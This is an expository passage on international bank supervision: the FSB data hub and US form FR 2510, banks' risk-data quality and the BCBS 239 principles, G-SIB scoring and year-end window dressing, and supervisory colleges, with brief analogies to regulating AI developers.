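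The United States implemented the result as form FR 2510, which collects the detailed institution-to-aggregate data from American G-SIBs. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data* (2025) describes the form's contents, and comparing them with the most detailed option of 2011 shows how much the FSB gave up.

| | Most detailed option, 2011 | US form FR 2510 |
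|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 in full detail; 38 more and 6 regions in less | The bank's 35 largest, if its exposure is above $2 billion |
| Sectors | 12 | 6, including "unallocated" |
| Currencies | 7, crossed with country | 7, not crossed with country |
| Maturities | 5 | 4 in the currency table, 3 in the country tables |
| Derivatives | Crossed with the other categories | Separate tables |
| Deadline | 4 weeks | 50 days, or 65 after the end of December |

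The form closely resembles the cheaper of the FSB's two designs. One table crosses instrument, currency and maturity, and a set of country tables crosses instrument and sector, with some detail on maturity. Neither combines currency with country, so the form can't be used to answer the question about dollar loans to Brazilian companies. The 2011 list of currencies included the borrower's local currency, which makes little sense in a table without countries. The American form lists the Chinese yuan instead.

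At the banks' request, the FSB also reduced the detail on financial firms other than banks. In 2011 it had called this detail a priority and proposed separate entries for hedge funds, money market funds, insurers and others. FR 2510 puts them all in one category. Supervisors may find some of the missing detail elsewhere. Very large funds can appear by name among a bank's top 50 counterparties, and the funding tables had a finer breakdown in 2015, when Schraa complained about it.

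The $2 billion threshold saves work and appears to lose little data. The Federal Reserve estimated that the form covers 97 percent of banks' claims on 79 countries. Coverage is 99 percent for advanced economies but only 65 percent for Africa and the Middle East. Because the threshold applies to each bank separately, it can hide a large total. If all eight American G-SIBs had lent $1.5 billion to the same small country, none would fill in a table for it, and $12 billion of lending would be missing from the country data. Pooling was supposed to reveal such totals. The FSB's draft guidelines of March 2015 allowed special requests for data on other countries, but someone would first have to suspect a problem there.

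The banks did not get everything they asked for. Schraa wanted to start with no more than 10 countries and to leave out contingent positions, such as guarantees, at least at first. The American form covers up to 35 countries and includes contingent liabilities.

The best compromise was on derivatives. The impact analysis had shown that breaking them down by the other categories was burdensome and added little. The banks offered instead to report them in three categories: contracts traded on exchanges, contracts settled through a clearing house (which stands between buyer and seller), and contracts made directly between two parties. FR 2510 uses these categories.

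The common return also avoids a dispute over accounting. Suppose two identical banks in different countries each hold two contracts with the same counterparty, one worth 10 to the bank and the other worth 9 to the counterparty. If only the first country's rules let a bank set the contracts against each other, the first bank reports an asset of 1 and the second an asset of 10. The Federal Reserve therefore collects the values before any set-off, which supervisors can compare across countries. Governments that wanted comparable returns from AI developers could similarly collect the inputs to a calculation when companies disagree about how to do it.

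### Later and less often than planned

The FSB intended to introduce the template in three steps, a year apart. Each took longer than planned.

| Phase | Main addition | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Largest counterparties, plus returns already collected for BIS statistics | End of 2012 | Began in March 2013 |
| Two | Largest providers of funding, and funding structure | End of 2013 | Rescheduled for 2015 |
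| Three | Detailed balance sheet | End of 2014 | First US data for 30 September 2019 |

A later FSB notice gives the new date for phase two. Even phase one was still being revised. By October 2014 banks were commenting on proposals for separate tables on governments and clearing houses, and asking for more time to assess such revisions, according to the IIF (2014).

Phase three was delayed the most. In mid-2015 Schraa expected the first live reports in late 2016 or early 2017, and warned that the date would slip if national agencies were slow to issue their final rules. The Federal Reserve issued the American rules in April 2019, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2019). The hub received the first American data in early 2020, about five years after the original target.

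The reports also became less frequent. In late 2008 the largest firms reported their top exposures every day, and from 2011 they did so weekly. By October 2023, according to Hsu, the hub was working with monthly and quarterly datasets. In return, supervisors got data on funding and whole balance sheets, which the early lists lacked. A detailed balance sheet that arrives seven weeks after the end of the quarter can show how a risk has built up over a year, but it is of little use for following a bank run.

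The seven-week deadline had to be negotiated. In 2011 the British Bankers' Association thought banks could report the quarterly data within four weeks. By 2015, when banks knew more about what the return involved, some found seven weeks too short, especially at the end of the year, and Schraa proposed an outer limit of 90 days. The extra fifteen days that American banks get after December look like a concession to this complaint.

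The United States still collects the phase three data. In 2025 the Federal Reserve renewed FR 2510 for three years without changes, and its *FR 2510* page gives no end date. The evidence for other countries is indirect. The IMF and the FSB reported in 2022 that the relevant jurisdictions had begun to send such data, and the Federal Reserve's 2025 statement refers to matching collections abroad, but neither document names the countries. At least some other countries were probably still taking part in 2025, since the Federal Reserve justified the renewal by the value of combining American data with theirs, but this does not show that every member still collects the data.

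The running cost for American banks looks modest. The Federal Reserve estimated that each return takes 579 hours, including 478 for the country tables. For eight banks reporting four times a year, that is 18,528 hours and about $1.3 million a year, or roughly $167,000 per bank. But the Federal Reserve based the hours on a similar form rather than measuring them, and the estimate appears to leave out building new systems, for which the International Banking Federation had expected very high initial costs.

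The Federal Reserve invited comments on the renewal and received none. But in a separate consultation, an American trade association asked regulators to merge FR 2510 into an older report on foreign exposures. It argued that the two forms draw on the same data and that banks maintain separate procedures for each. The summary *Bank Policy Institute Recommends Changes to Country Exposure Reporting Forms* adds that the association wanted the older report to adopt FR 2510's limit of 35 countries and its $2 billion threshold. Evidently, at least some of the duplication that Wright had warned of in 2011 had come about.

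### From a bank's books to the hub's report

To see where the template matters, suppose that Bank A's claim of 18 on insurer X has two parts. Bank A's London subsidiary can claim 11 from X's subsidiary in Bermuda, and its New York office can claim 7 from X itself.

Bank A's head office first has to recognise that the two claims belong together. The names in its files may not show this, since the London office may have recorded the Bermuda company under an abbreviation or an old name. The legal entity identifier addresses this problem by giving each legal entity its own 20-character code, which is the same in every bank's records. If all three banks use it, the hub can tell that they are dealing with the same Bermuda company, even if they record its name differently.

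The Bermuda company and X have different codes, however, because they are separate legal entities. To add 11 and 7, Bank A also needs to know that X owns the Bermuda company. The FSB therefore wanted a shared register of major banks' group structures, and guidelines on which subsidiaries to count. Somebody has to keep similar ownership records for other counterparties, such as insurers.

If Bank A misses the link, it reports two unrelated claims. The total for X then falls from 54 to 43, or to 36 if the claim of 7 is too small for Bank A's list of 50. The identifier was still being developed in 2011, when the British Bankers' Association told the FSB that the cost of the counterparty tables would depend heavily on common identifiers. In 2015 Schraa was still urging authorities to extend it to all counterparties as fast as possible, so coverage was evidently incomplete.

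Once Bank A has combined its claims and worked out the effect of collateral and hedges, it sends the figures to its national authority. Under the FSB's plan, the authority checks their quality and consistency and forwards them to the hub in Basel. The hub makes further checks, raises doubtful figures with the authority and stores the data in a standard form. It can then add Bank A's 18 to the 16 from Bank B and the 20 from Bank C.

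According to the BIS, the hub's reports cover the links between the reporting banks and their exposures to key counterparties. Bank A's home supervisor sent in Bank A's figure and gets it back alongside the other banks' claims, so its designated staff can learn that Bank A accounts for a third of the claims on X.

### Checking one bank's claim against another's liability

When one reporting bank lends to another, both record the loan. The hub began receiving the lender's side in phase one and the borrower's side in phase two, so it could in principle compare them and find mistakes that neither home supervisor would notice alone. Neither Hsu nor the BIS mentions such a comparison, and the design of the tables would allow only a partial one.

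Two banks can report different totals for their dealings with each other even when both report correctly. Suppose Bank A has placed a deposit of 5 with Bank B, lent it 4 through a repo with collateral of the same value, and bought 3 of its bonds. Bank A reports a net exposure of 8, because the collateral covers the repo. Bank B reports the deposit and the repo as funding of 9 from Bank A. It leaves out the bonds because it does not know that Bank A holds them. Schraa explained that a bank usually cannot tell who owns its debt, because investors hold bonds through layers of custodians and clearing systems.

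Comparing the returns line by line works better. Both should show a principal of 5 for the deposit and 4 for the repo. If Bank A reports a deposit of 5 and Bank B reports 2, the hub has reason to ask both supervisors for an explanation. The cause may be an error, or the two banks may have used different dates or counted different subsidiaries. The deposit may also appear in only one return, since it can be among Bank B's 50 largest sources of funding without Bank B being one of Bank A's 50 largest exposures.

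When a bank deals with a firm outside the arrangement, the hub gets only the bank's figures. Insurer X, for example, does not report to the hub, so the hub cannot check the reported claims of 54 on X against X's own accounts. X's supervisor may have those accounts but would have to agree to share them.

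## Getting banks to report on time and correctly

The hub can query a doubtful figure, but only a bank's home supervisor can make the bank correct it. The quality of the pooled data therefore depends on what banks can produce and how hard their supervisors press them. In January 2014 the Senior Supervisors Group reviewed how well banks had produced the Top 20 lists, which the hub had taken over in March 2013. The group called the banks' progress since the crisis "largely unsatisfactory".

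### How nineteen banks did in 2012

The review covered the 19 banks that were sending lists at the end of 2012: six American, three Canadian, three British and seven from continental Europe. The evidence came from the group's secretariat, the New York Fed, which could see when each list arrived and check it for errors, and from each bank's yearly self-assessment of its systems and difficulties.

The group judged banks on whether they reported on time, how well they added up exposures across the whole company, and how good their data was. To be on time, a bank had to send its list every week within three business days. To meet the standard for adding up exposures, it had to capture at least 95 percent of its exposures to the counterparties it listed. It also had to report seven key measures as the instructions defined them and update each one on a schedule that ranged from daily for derivatives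 to monthly for ordinary loans. The secretariat judged data quality by the number and seriousness of a bank's errors, and rated as severe any error that could materially change the results of the analysis.

| Test | Result for 2012 | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly list within three business days | 13 of 19 banks passed | Secretariat |
| At least 95 percent of exposures captured | 19 of 19 | Banks' self-assessments |
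| Seven measures reported as defined | 16 of 19 | Banks' self-assessments |
| Seven measures updated often enough | 9 of 19 | Banks' self-assessments |
| Data quality | "Many" banks below the standard | Secretariat |

Most of the late banks were in the European Union. Five EU banks could not meet the three-day limit, and two sent their lists only every two weeks or every month. The Canadian banks consistently reported within two days because their supervisors had asked them to.

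The banks said they had captured 95 percent of their exposures, but the secretariat could hardly check this, since an outsider does not know what a bank has left out. Even if the banks were right, their lists could still contain wrong amounts. If Bank A includes its claim on insurer X but enters 81 instead of 18, the pooled total comes to 117 instead of 54.

The poor result on updating came largely from one measure, the credit valuation adjustment, which is the amount a bank takes off the value of its derivatives to allow for the chance that the other party will fail. Eighteen banks could update their derivatives exposures every day, but only nine could update the adjustment every week. One did not calculate it at all, and two others calculated it less often than in 2011. An old figure may do little harm in a quiet month, but in a crisis the chance of failure can change daily.

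In 2012, 85 percent of the banks said that they had automated at least 80 percent of their data feeds, up from 56 percent in 2010. But the secretariat found that errors in general had not fallen in proportion, and that overall data quality declined in 2012. Severe errors became rarer over the life of the project. The most common problems were sudden jumps and breaks in trend, which a bank should be able to spot before it sends the list.

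The group published no count of errors, so outsiders cannot test this verdict, but the banks' own answers support it. Fourteen of the 19 reported trouble checking their data adequately before submission, and 13 had trouble investigating large movements. At least 14 banks had therefore vouched for the coverage of lists they found hard to check.

### Why the errors persisted

Many banks still relied on staff to reconcile figures from different systems by hand and ask experts in other offices to confirm them. This manual work was also the main reason for late lists, because banks ran out of time for their checks. When supervisors relaxed the timetable in April 2011, they expected banks to use the extra days to check their data better. Quality declined the following year, so the extra time was evidently not enough by itself.

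Two American banks sent worse data in 2012 than in earlier years, mainly because of turnover in the teams that produced the lists, where new staff let the quality controls lapse. A bank can therefore pass a review one year and fail the next without any change to its computer systems.

The review also found that banks were more likely to report on time, or to improve quickly until they could, when their home supervisors treated the exercise as a priority. The group gave no figures for this, and the supervisors who pressed hardest may have had better-run banks to begin with. But the Canadian case also suggests that pressure from supervisors helps, which is plausible because a bank has little reason to spend money on a return that its own supervisor ignores.

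Even if Bank A's supervisor insists on perfect figures from Bank A, the pooled total for insurer X can still be wrong because Bank B's supervisor has other priorities. The group therefore asked supervisors to commit more time to the work once the hub took over, and to examine how their banks produced the figures.

It helps if banks use the figures themselves. After the switch to weekly reporting, one British and one American bank kept compiling the list every day for their own managers. This made supervisors more confident that these two could report daily in a crisis.

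### Why supervisors welcomed confessions

As the project went on, several banks told supervisors about more errors in their own data and sent in more corrections. The group called this "invaluable", because there are many kinds of error that an outsider's checks cannot find.

Suppose Bank A leaves out a small subsidiary and reports a claim of 15 on insurer X instead of 18. If it made the same mistake last week, the secretariat sees no sudden jump, and 15 is as plausible as 18. Only someone with access to Bank A's books can find the missing 3. When the bank reports the mistake, its supervisor gets the right figure, learns where the bank's systems are weak, and has some evidence that the bank checks its own work.

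The number of errors a bank reports is a poor measure of how many it makes, because a bank that reports none may have excellent data or may not be checking for errors. If a supervisor penalised every correction, banks would soon submit fewer corrections without improving their data.

### Principles for a bank's own data

A bank that cannot add up its exposures for supervisors probably cannot do it for its own managers either. In January 2013 the Basel Committee issued principles, known as BCBS 239, on how banks should combine and report data on their risks. Under the eleven that apply to banks, the board is responsible for the quality of risk data, and systems should work in a crisis as well as in normal times. Data should be accurate, complete and timely, and a bank should be able to answer unforeseen questions.

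The banks the FSB named as G-SIBs in 2011 and 2012 had until the beginning of 2016 to comply with the principles. The Committee could not compel them, since its decisions "have no legal force" (Basel Committee, 2026). Some countries never wrote the principles into their national rules, though all supported adopting them.

The Basel Committee has followed the banks' progress in a series of reports. In the 2013 and 2015 editions of *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation*, the banks themselves predicted whether they would meet the deadline. Later counts use supervisors' ratings. These include a count that the trade publication A-Team Insight reported after the deadline had passed, and the counts in the Committee's 2020 edition and, most recently, its 2023 edition.

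| Date | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Banks | 10 of 30 expected to miss the deadline |
| 2014 | Banks | 14 of 31 expected to miss it |
| After the deadline of January 2016 | Supervisors | 1 bank complied fully |
| 2017 | Supervisors | 3 |
| End of 2018 | Supervisors | None |
| June 2022 | Supervisors | 2 of 31 |

In 2014, 17 banks had not said they would miss the deadline for complying with the principles. After it passed, supervisors found only one bank that fully complied. In 2022, banks still tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for years while running long projects to repair serious faults in their data. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly and thought the faults fell outside them.

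Full compliance is a demanding test, however, because a bank has to satisfy all 11 principles. If 80 percent of banks fully met each principle, and success on one had no bearing on success on another, about 9 percent of banks would meet all 11 (0.8 multiplied by itself 11 times). That is fewer than three banks out of 31. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a bank that does well on one principle probably does well on others. But it shows how the number of fully compliant banks can stay close to zero while most banks do fairly well. In 2022 supervisors rated most banks as largely or fully compliant across the principles.

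The trend in ratings is more worrying than the count. Average ratings rose between 2017 and 2022, but most of the clear improvement came before 2019. After that, average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of risk reports fell, and one bank dropped to the lowest rating on governance. Stricter inspections may explain part of the decline. The pandemic also exposed weaknesses that supervisors had not seen before. When supervisors asked for detailed figures at short notice, some banks had to go back to compiling them by hand.

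The Committee gave much the same causes as the Senior Supervisors Group had nine years earlier. Banks had old, incompatible systems, and several had underestimated the work of replacing them. Their boards often gave the projects too little money and attention. The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), gives no new count. It describes continuing trouble tracing figures to their origin and producing reports on request, and says that groups with many foreign subsidiaries find it especially hard to combine their data.

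### Letters, reviews and fines

Supervisors have mostly responded to poor risk data by sending letters or ordering a bank to commission an independent review. They have very rarely raised a bank's capital requirement or restricted its dividends, even where progress was slow. In 2023 the Basel Committee urged them to consider such measures for long-standing failings. It also recommended more inspections and fire drills, in which a bank has to produce figures at short notice as if it were in a crisis.

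The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has since become stricter. In May 2024 it published a guide to what it expects of banks' risk data, and it has prioritised tougher measures against banks with long-standing failings. The ECB and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) have also fined banks for faulty returns.

| Bank | Authority | Fine | What went wrong |
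|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup's UK operations | PRA, 2019 | £44 million | Weak controls over regulatory returns between 2014 and 2018 |
| Standard Chartered | PRA, 2021 | £46.55 million | Five errors in a measure of its access to US dollars, and a delay in telling the PRA about a problem |
| Goldman Sachs Bank Europe | ECB | €6.63 million | Risk weights that were too low for some corporate exposures, in eight quarterly returns between 2019 and 2021 |

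All three cases concerned returns filed under British or European rules, not data for the hub. A risk weight determines how much capital a bank must hold against a loan, so Goldman Sachs's error made it appear to need less capital than it did. The Standard Chartered case fits what the Senior Supervisors Group had said about banks admitting mistakes. The PRA punished the bank partly for its lack of openness, which gives other banks a reason to report their mistakes promptly. A fine for the error alone could discourage them from doing so.

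### What a higher score costs

Banks also report through their national authorities for the yearly assessment that decides which of them are G-SIBs. This collection is separate from the hub and much less secret. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page links to the figures for each bank in the main sample. Membership is also wider, with 19 Chinese banks in that sample for the end of 2024, although China probably does not take part in the hub.

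The assessment uses 13 indicators in five categories. For each indicator, the Committee divides a bank's figure by the total for all the banks in the main sample and expresses the result in basis points. It averages the indicators within each category, caps one category, and then averages all five to get the bank's score. A bank that scores at least 130 is normally a G-SIB, though supervisors can override the result. The score also places the bank in a "bucket" that determines how much extra capital it needs, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

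| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0 percent |
| 230–329 | 1.5 percent |
| 330–429 | 2.0 percent |
| 430–529 | 2.5 percent |
| 530–629 | 3.5 percent |

Because banks are scored relative to one another, an error in one bank's data changes every other bank's score. The Committee therefore reviews the data from June to August, and banks must publish any corrected figures in the quarter after the review ends. The corrections have usually been too small to move a bank from one bucket to another.

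Moving up a bucket is expensive for a bank. Walker (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that, under the latest assessment, the extra capital requirement will rise to 2 percent for the French bank BNP Paribas and fall to 1 percent for the Japanese bank MUFG. Banks close to a threshold have a strong reason to reduce their scores, and most of the indicators have covered only the last day of the reporting year.

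A hypothetical bank has a score of 240. For most of the year, its derivatives contracts have a face value of €36 trillion, which is 5 percent, or 500 basis points, of the sample's €720 trillion. The face value of derivatives is one of three indicators in one of the five categories, so it has a weight of one fifteenth and adds 33 points to the bank's score.

Just before the end of December, the bank cuts its contracts to €24 trillion. The total for the sample falls to €708 trillion, the bank's share drops to 339 basis points, and the indicator adds only 23 points to its score. The score falls to 229, one point below the threshold, so the extra capital requirement drops from 1.5 to 1 percent. If the bank has risk-weighted assets of €600 billion, it needs €3 billion less capital. If capital costs it 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing does, it saves €150 million a year, which is more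 than the three fines combined.

The return is correct because the bank did have €24 trillion of contracts on the reporting date, so no error check would flag it.

### Shrinking at the end of December

Regulators call this behaviour window dressing. Banks do less of certain kinds of business at the end of the year, but that alone does not prove they are trying to lower their scores. Their clients may trade less over the holidays. Banks may also be responding to other rules that use year-end figures, such as taxes on bank balance sheets and contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks. In that case they would still be gaming the rules, but reforming the G-SIB assessment would not solve the problem.

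To separate these causes, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) uses quarterly data on 70 large banks from 16 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2022. The extra capital requirements took effect in 2016, so the data cover several years before and after the change. The paper compares banks close to a threshold, which could gain most from a small cut, with banks further away. This method is called difference-in-differences, and some invented figures show how it works.

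| | Average year-end fall before 2016 | Average year-end fall from 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks close to a threshold | 4 percent | 12 percent | 8 points |
| Banks further away | 4 percent | 7 percent | 3 points |

Holidays and balance-sheet taxes should affect both groups similarly. If they account for the 3-point change among the banks further away, the remaining 5 points among the banks close to a threshold must have another cause, and the thresholds are the obvious explanation. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. Naylor and his co-authors found that the groups had behaved similarly before the rule, and allowed for differences in size, business model, capital and location.

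*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, a summary of the research, explains that the researchers studied derivatives and repos because these are especially easy to cut for a short time. They estimated that the G-SIB rules caused year-end reductions of about €30 trillion in the face value of derivatives, which is about 5 percent of the world total and around half of the year-end fall. The results for repos pointed in the same direction but were less robust.

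A €30 trillion fall in face value can come with a much smaller fall in risk. Two contracts that offset each other add to the face value but carry little market risk, so a bank can cancel both and look much smaller while its risk barely changes. The estimate also leaves about half of the year-end fall to other causes, so the innocent explanations may well be partly right. But banks far from a threshold may also have trimmed their figures a little to lower their scores, in which case the comparison would understate the effect.

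Earlier research, summarised by Naylor and colleagues, suggests that the distortion affects which banks have to hold more capital. Garcia and colleagues compared EU banks' year-end scores with estimates for the neighbouring quarters and concluded that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had faced lower requirements than they otherwise would have, and that three of these had avoided being named as G-SIBs. Other banks lose from the practice, because scores depend on each bank's share of the total. Banks that trade in financial markets can shrink more easily than banks that mainly lend to households and firms, so the lenders' shares and scores rise.

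In their reply to the Committee's 2024 consultation, three trade associations for banks and derivatives dealers, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, denied that there was robust evidence of window dressing. Their members would bear the cost of any reform, so they had a reason to be sceptical. The three researchers worked for the Bank of England, the BIS and the ECB, so they were not disinterested either. Their work is hard for outsiders to repeat, because the data are confidential and the researchers could analyse them only at the BIS. Still, the researchers have the stronger case, at least for derivatives, because holidays cannot easily explain why banks close to a threshold began to shrink more than others once the thresholds mattered.

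### From one day to an average

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window dressing "unacceptable" because it defeats the purpose of the rules and can disrupt markets. In March 2024 the Committee proposed that banks report most indicators as an average over the year. How well this works depends on how many days go into the average. Suppose the invented bank has €36 trillion of contracts all year except in the last ten days of December, when it has €24 trillion.

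| Basis of the figure | Amount reported |
|---|---|
| Last day of the year | €24 trillion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €33 trillion |
| Average of twelve month-ends | €35 trillion |
| Average of all days | €35.7 trillion |

Any of these averages would keep the bank's score above 230. But if the Committee averaged only quarter-end figures, the bank could shrink four times a year and report €24 trillion again. With a daily average, it would have to stay small for most of the year, so it would really be a smaller bank. The Committee saw benefits in making daily averages the default, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"* (2024).

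Daily figures are also the hardest to produce, as the Top 20 project showed. The Committee was willing to consider exceptions for indicators that banks could not easily measure that often, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024). But it saw advantages in applying the new method widely. Banks that still reported year-end figures could window-dress them, and their shares would not be comparable with those of banks that reported averages.

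Some evidence from another rule, the leverage ratio, suggests that averaging works. The ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Banks in the EU could calculate it from positions at the end of the quarter, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. According to research that Naylor and his co-authors cite, EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. If governments measured AI developers on a date known in advance, for example by their computing power in use on 31 December, the companies could similarly lower their figures for that day.

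On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing in the G-SIB assessment, more than two and a half years after its proposal, and opened a consultation on the wider method. Banks outside the main sample currently have to report if their total exposures are above €200 billion. Raising that threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 of them, or about 60 percent, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026). These banks receive no scores and do not count towards the totals, so leaving them out would not change any other bank's capital requirement.

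## Sharing what is known about one bank: supervisory colleges

Even an accurate return covers only the items in its template. It can show that Bank B has a claim of 16 on insurer X, but not whether Bank B's managers understand the risk or whether one of its foreign subsidiaries is badly run. Supervisors exchange this kind of information in supervisory colleges. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026), a chapter of its current guidelines, defines a college as "a set of ongoing relationships among supervisors", which includes meetings, calls, letters, e-mails and secure websites.

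| | The hub | A supervisory college |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Many large banks together | One bank |
| Members | Home supervisors of the reporting banks | The bank's home supervisor and the host supervisors it invites |
| What they share | Figures in a common template | Figures, inspection findings, plans, and opinions on the bank's managers and controls |
| Who runs it | The BIS, overseen by the Hub Governance Group | The home supervisor |

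A college generally makes no decisions. If a host supervisor thinks that Bank B's local subsidiary needs more capital, it can consult the other members, but it has to use its own legal powers to make the subsidiary raise the money.

Supervisors of large banks had cooperated in similar ways for decades. They began to turn these arrangements into formal colleges in the years before the 2008 crisis and did so faster afterwards, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014). The Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) lists the 68 banking groups, from 20 countries, that had a college by March 2015. Among the G-SIBs, only Wells Fargo and the French group BPCE had none, because neither did much business outside its home supervisor's territory. Five Chinese banks had colleges, although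 China probably does not take part in the hub. A government may find a college easier to accept than a pool, because its supervisor discusses one bank at a time with foreign authorities it has chosen.

### What the home supervisor does

The home supervisor designs and runs the college. The Basel Committee's guidelines describe how to do this, but they are not binding, and the Committee does not cover them in its formal assessments of how countries apply its standards.

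The home supervisor first chooses the college's members. The Basel Committee asks home supervisors to consider a subsidiary's importance to its host country as well as to the bank, but leaves the choice to them. The two can differ widely. Suppose that Bank B has assets of $2,000 billion, of which $20 billion belong to a subsidiary in a small country, and that all the banks in that country have combined assets of $50 billion. The subsidiary makes up 1 percent of the group but 40 percent of the country's banking system. Similarly, a small country could bring in a tiny part of a frontier AI developer's revenue but depend heavily on the developer's systems.

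Home supervisors told the Basel Committee in 2014 and early 2015 that they also looked at where a bank was growing fast, where it had regional processing centres, and how important its managers considered each country. Membership had caused some of the sharpest disagreements between home and host supervisors, though these seemed to have eased. Some hosts had turned down invitations because attending took too much time and money.

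The home supervisor can split the members into groups. A core college consists of the few supervisors who oversee the parts of the bank that take most of its risks, and it can have as few as two members. A universal college includes more hosts, though not necessarily all of them. Practice varies widely. One G-SIB's college had a core with five host countries and an extended college with ten more. Another had four host countries in its core and no wider group, and a third put 38 supervisors in a single college.

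Supervisors split a college because a larger one may share less. The Basel Committee warns that the number of members "can be inversely proportional" to how effectively they share information. Time is part of the problem, since a round in which each of 38 supervisors speaks for ten minutes takes more than six hours. Supervisors are also more careful in front of a large audience, because any member might leak what it hears. The core college therefore gets more detail, and some documents, such as the bank's capital and liquidity plans, may go only to its members. The home supervisor decides what each group receives. It should tell the other members about any outcome that affects or may affect them, but it also judges which outcomes those are.

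Members need confidentiality agreements, usually memoranda of understanding between two authorities, before they can share confidential information. According to the guidelines, supervisors should check before signing whether there is enough cross-border business to justify an agreement, whether the other country's law protects information as well as their own does, and whether they can rely on the other authority in practice.

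In the typical memorandum that the Basel Committee outlined in 2014, each side promises to use what it learns only for lawful supervision. It agrees to ask the authority that supplied the information before passing it to anyone else, and that authority may refuse or set conditions. If a court or parliament forces it to disclose something, it promptly tells that authority. Each side also promises to tell the other about serious problems and penalties at the bank's offices in its own country.

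Agreements between pairs of authorities become hard to manage in a large group. A college of *n* supervisors contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a memorandum for each pair means 21 memoranda in a core college of seven and 703 in a college of 38. The hub avoided this by having all its members join one framework. Outside Europe, almost no college had a memorandum covering all its members in 2015, although members of some colleges had signed a confidentiality agreement written for that college alone.

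The home supervisor also sets the agenda. It should send papers early enough for members to prepare and to choose the right person to attend, since a senior official may not know the details and a specialist may not be able to make commitments for their authority. Core colleges of the largest banks should meet at least once a year. The bank's executives usually attend part of the meeting, and the home supervisor typically discusses their presentation with them beforehand. This tends to make the presentation more useful, but also gives the home supervisor some influence over what host supervisors hear from the bank.

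One home supervisor improved the discussion at a core college meeting by sending members questions beforehand about how well the bank's internal auditors worked in each country. The bank's chief auditor answered questions at the meeting, and the supervisors then talked among themselves. Afterwards they received a revised set of questions to discuss next time. A host supervisor that chose to investigate further could draw on what it had heard from head office and the other hosts.

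The risk assessment is central to a college's work. Commonly, the home supervisor of Bank B presents its view of the whole group's risks, each host presents its view of the subsidiary or branch in its country, and the home supervisor revises its assessment where necessary. A host may report, for example, that local managers ignore a lending limit set by head office, which would not appear in a table of exposures and which the home supervisor might not discover on its own.

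Members can also share figures. The guidelines' examples include a large bank's exposures to its main host countries and its dependence on funding from them, with data from "global initiatives where feasible". This presumably lets Bank B's home supervisor show a host some of the figures Bank B reports for the hub, but not other banks' figures.

Finally, the home supervisor follows up by recording what members agreed to do, checking that joint work gets done, and coordinating what members tell the bank. One home supervisor described in the 2015 report sends the bank a summary of the issues supervisors raised in private and expects a written account of how the bank has dealt with them. Many banks wanted more feedback from their colleges than they got.

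### What a host left outside can ask for

If Bank B's home supervisor leaves out the small country, the host supervisor can ask why, and under the Basel Committee's guidelines it should get an open answer. The Committee also encourages the home supervisor to consider other ways of keeping in touch, such as direct contact or workshops on particular topics. The host should first ask the bank's local managers for information about the group. If they cannot provide it, the host can ask the home supervisor, which "will endeavour" to help as far as the law allows, provided the request is relevant, important and proportionate.

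The home supervisor judges whether the request meets these conditions, and the guidelines give the host no right of appeal. The host can demand information from the subsidiary, which it supervises. But the subsidiary's managers may know little about the rest of the group, which is why the host wanted to join the college.

### Where home and host interests conflict

In ordinary years both supervisors want the whole of Bank B to be sound, but their interests diverge when the bank gets into trouble.

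Suppose the parent company is running short of cash while the subsidiary in the small country has $3 billion to spare. The home supervisor wants the subsidiary to lend the money to the parent, which might save the group. The host supervisor would rather keep the money in the country to protect local depositors if the parent fails. If the home supervisor warns the host early, the host can order the subsidiary not to lend, and the parent's shortage gets worse. The home supervisor therefore has a reason to delay the warning, even if it has always been open in the past.

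A host supervisor may also have a reason to withhold information. If it reports that the subsidiary is in poor condition, the parent may sell the subsidiary or stop supporting it. But the host usually knows about only one part of the group, whereas the home supervisor has information about all of it, so the other members miss more when the home supervisor withholds information.

### What supervisors told the Basel Committee

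The Basel Committee has asked its members several times how well colleges work. It sent questionnaires in 2011 and 2012, but found the answers hard to interpret because colleges differed so much. For the 2015 report it instead used 13 case studies, in which supervisors from the Americas, Europe and Asia described colleges they led or attended. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) was based on surveys again, with detailed questions on sharing information, assessing risks and preparing for crises.

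Both reports found that sharing had improved. In 2015 it had improved mostly in the core colleges, and host supervisors outside them wanted to know more about what those colleges had discussed. At least one home supervisor responded by holding breakfast briefings for them. Two years later, members of core colleges still received the most information, followed by members of regional and EU colleges, then members of universal colleges.

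In 2017 home and host supervisors both tended to agree that colleges shared the right amount and kinds of information, but home supervisors more often agreed "strongly". However, home supervisors were in effect rating their own work, as the banks were when they rated their own risk data more highly than their supervisors did. Hosts can better judge whether they received what they needed, although they cannot know everything the home supervisor left out.

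Legal limits, which the Basel Committee described as "real or perceived", remained an obstacle. Countries' laws generally allowed supervisors to share information, but some confidential material still could not go to a college. When officials are unsure whether the law allows them to share something, the safe course is to refuse, even if a lawyer would have approved the disclosure. Supervisors also hesitated when a request did not explain why the information was needed.

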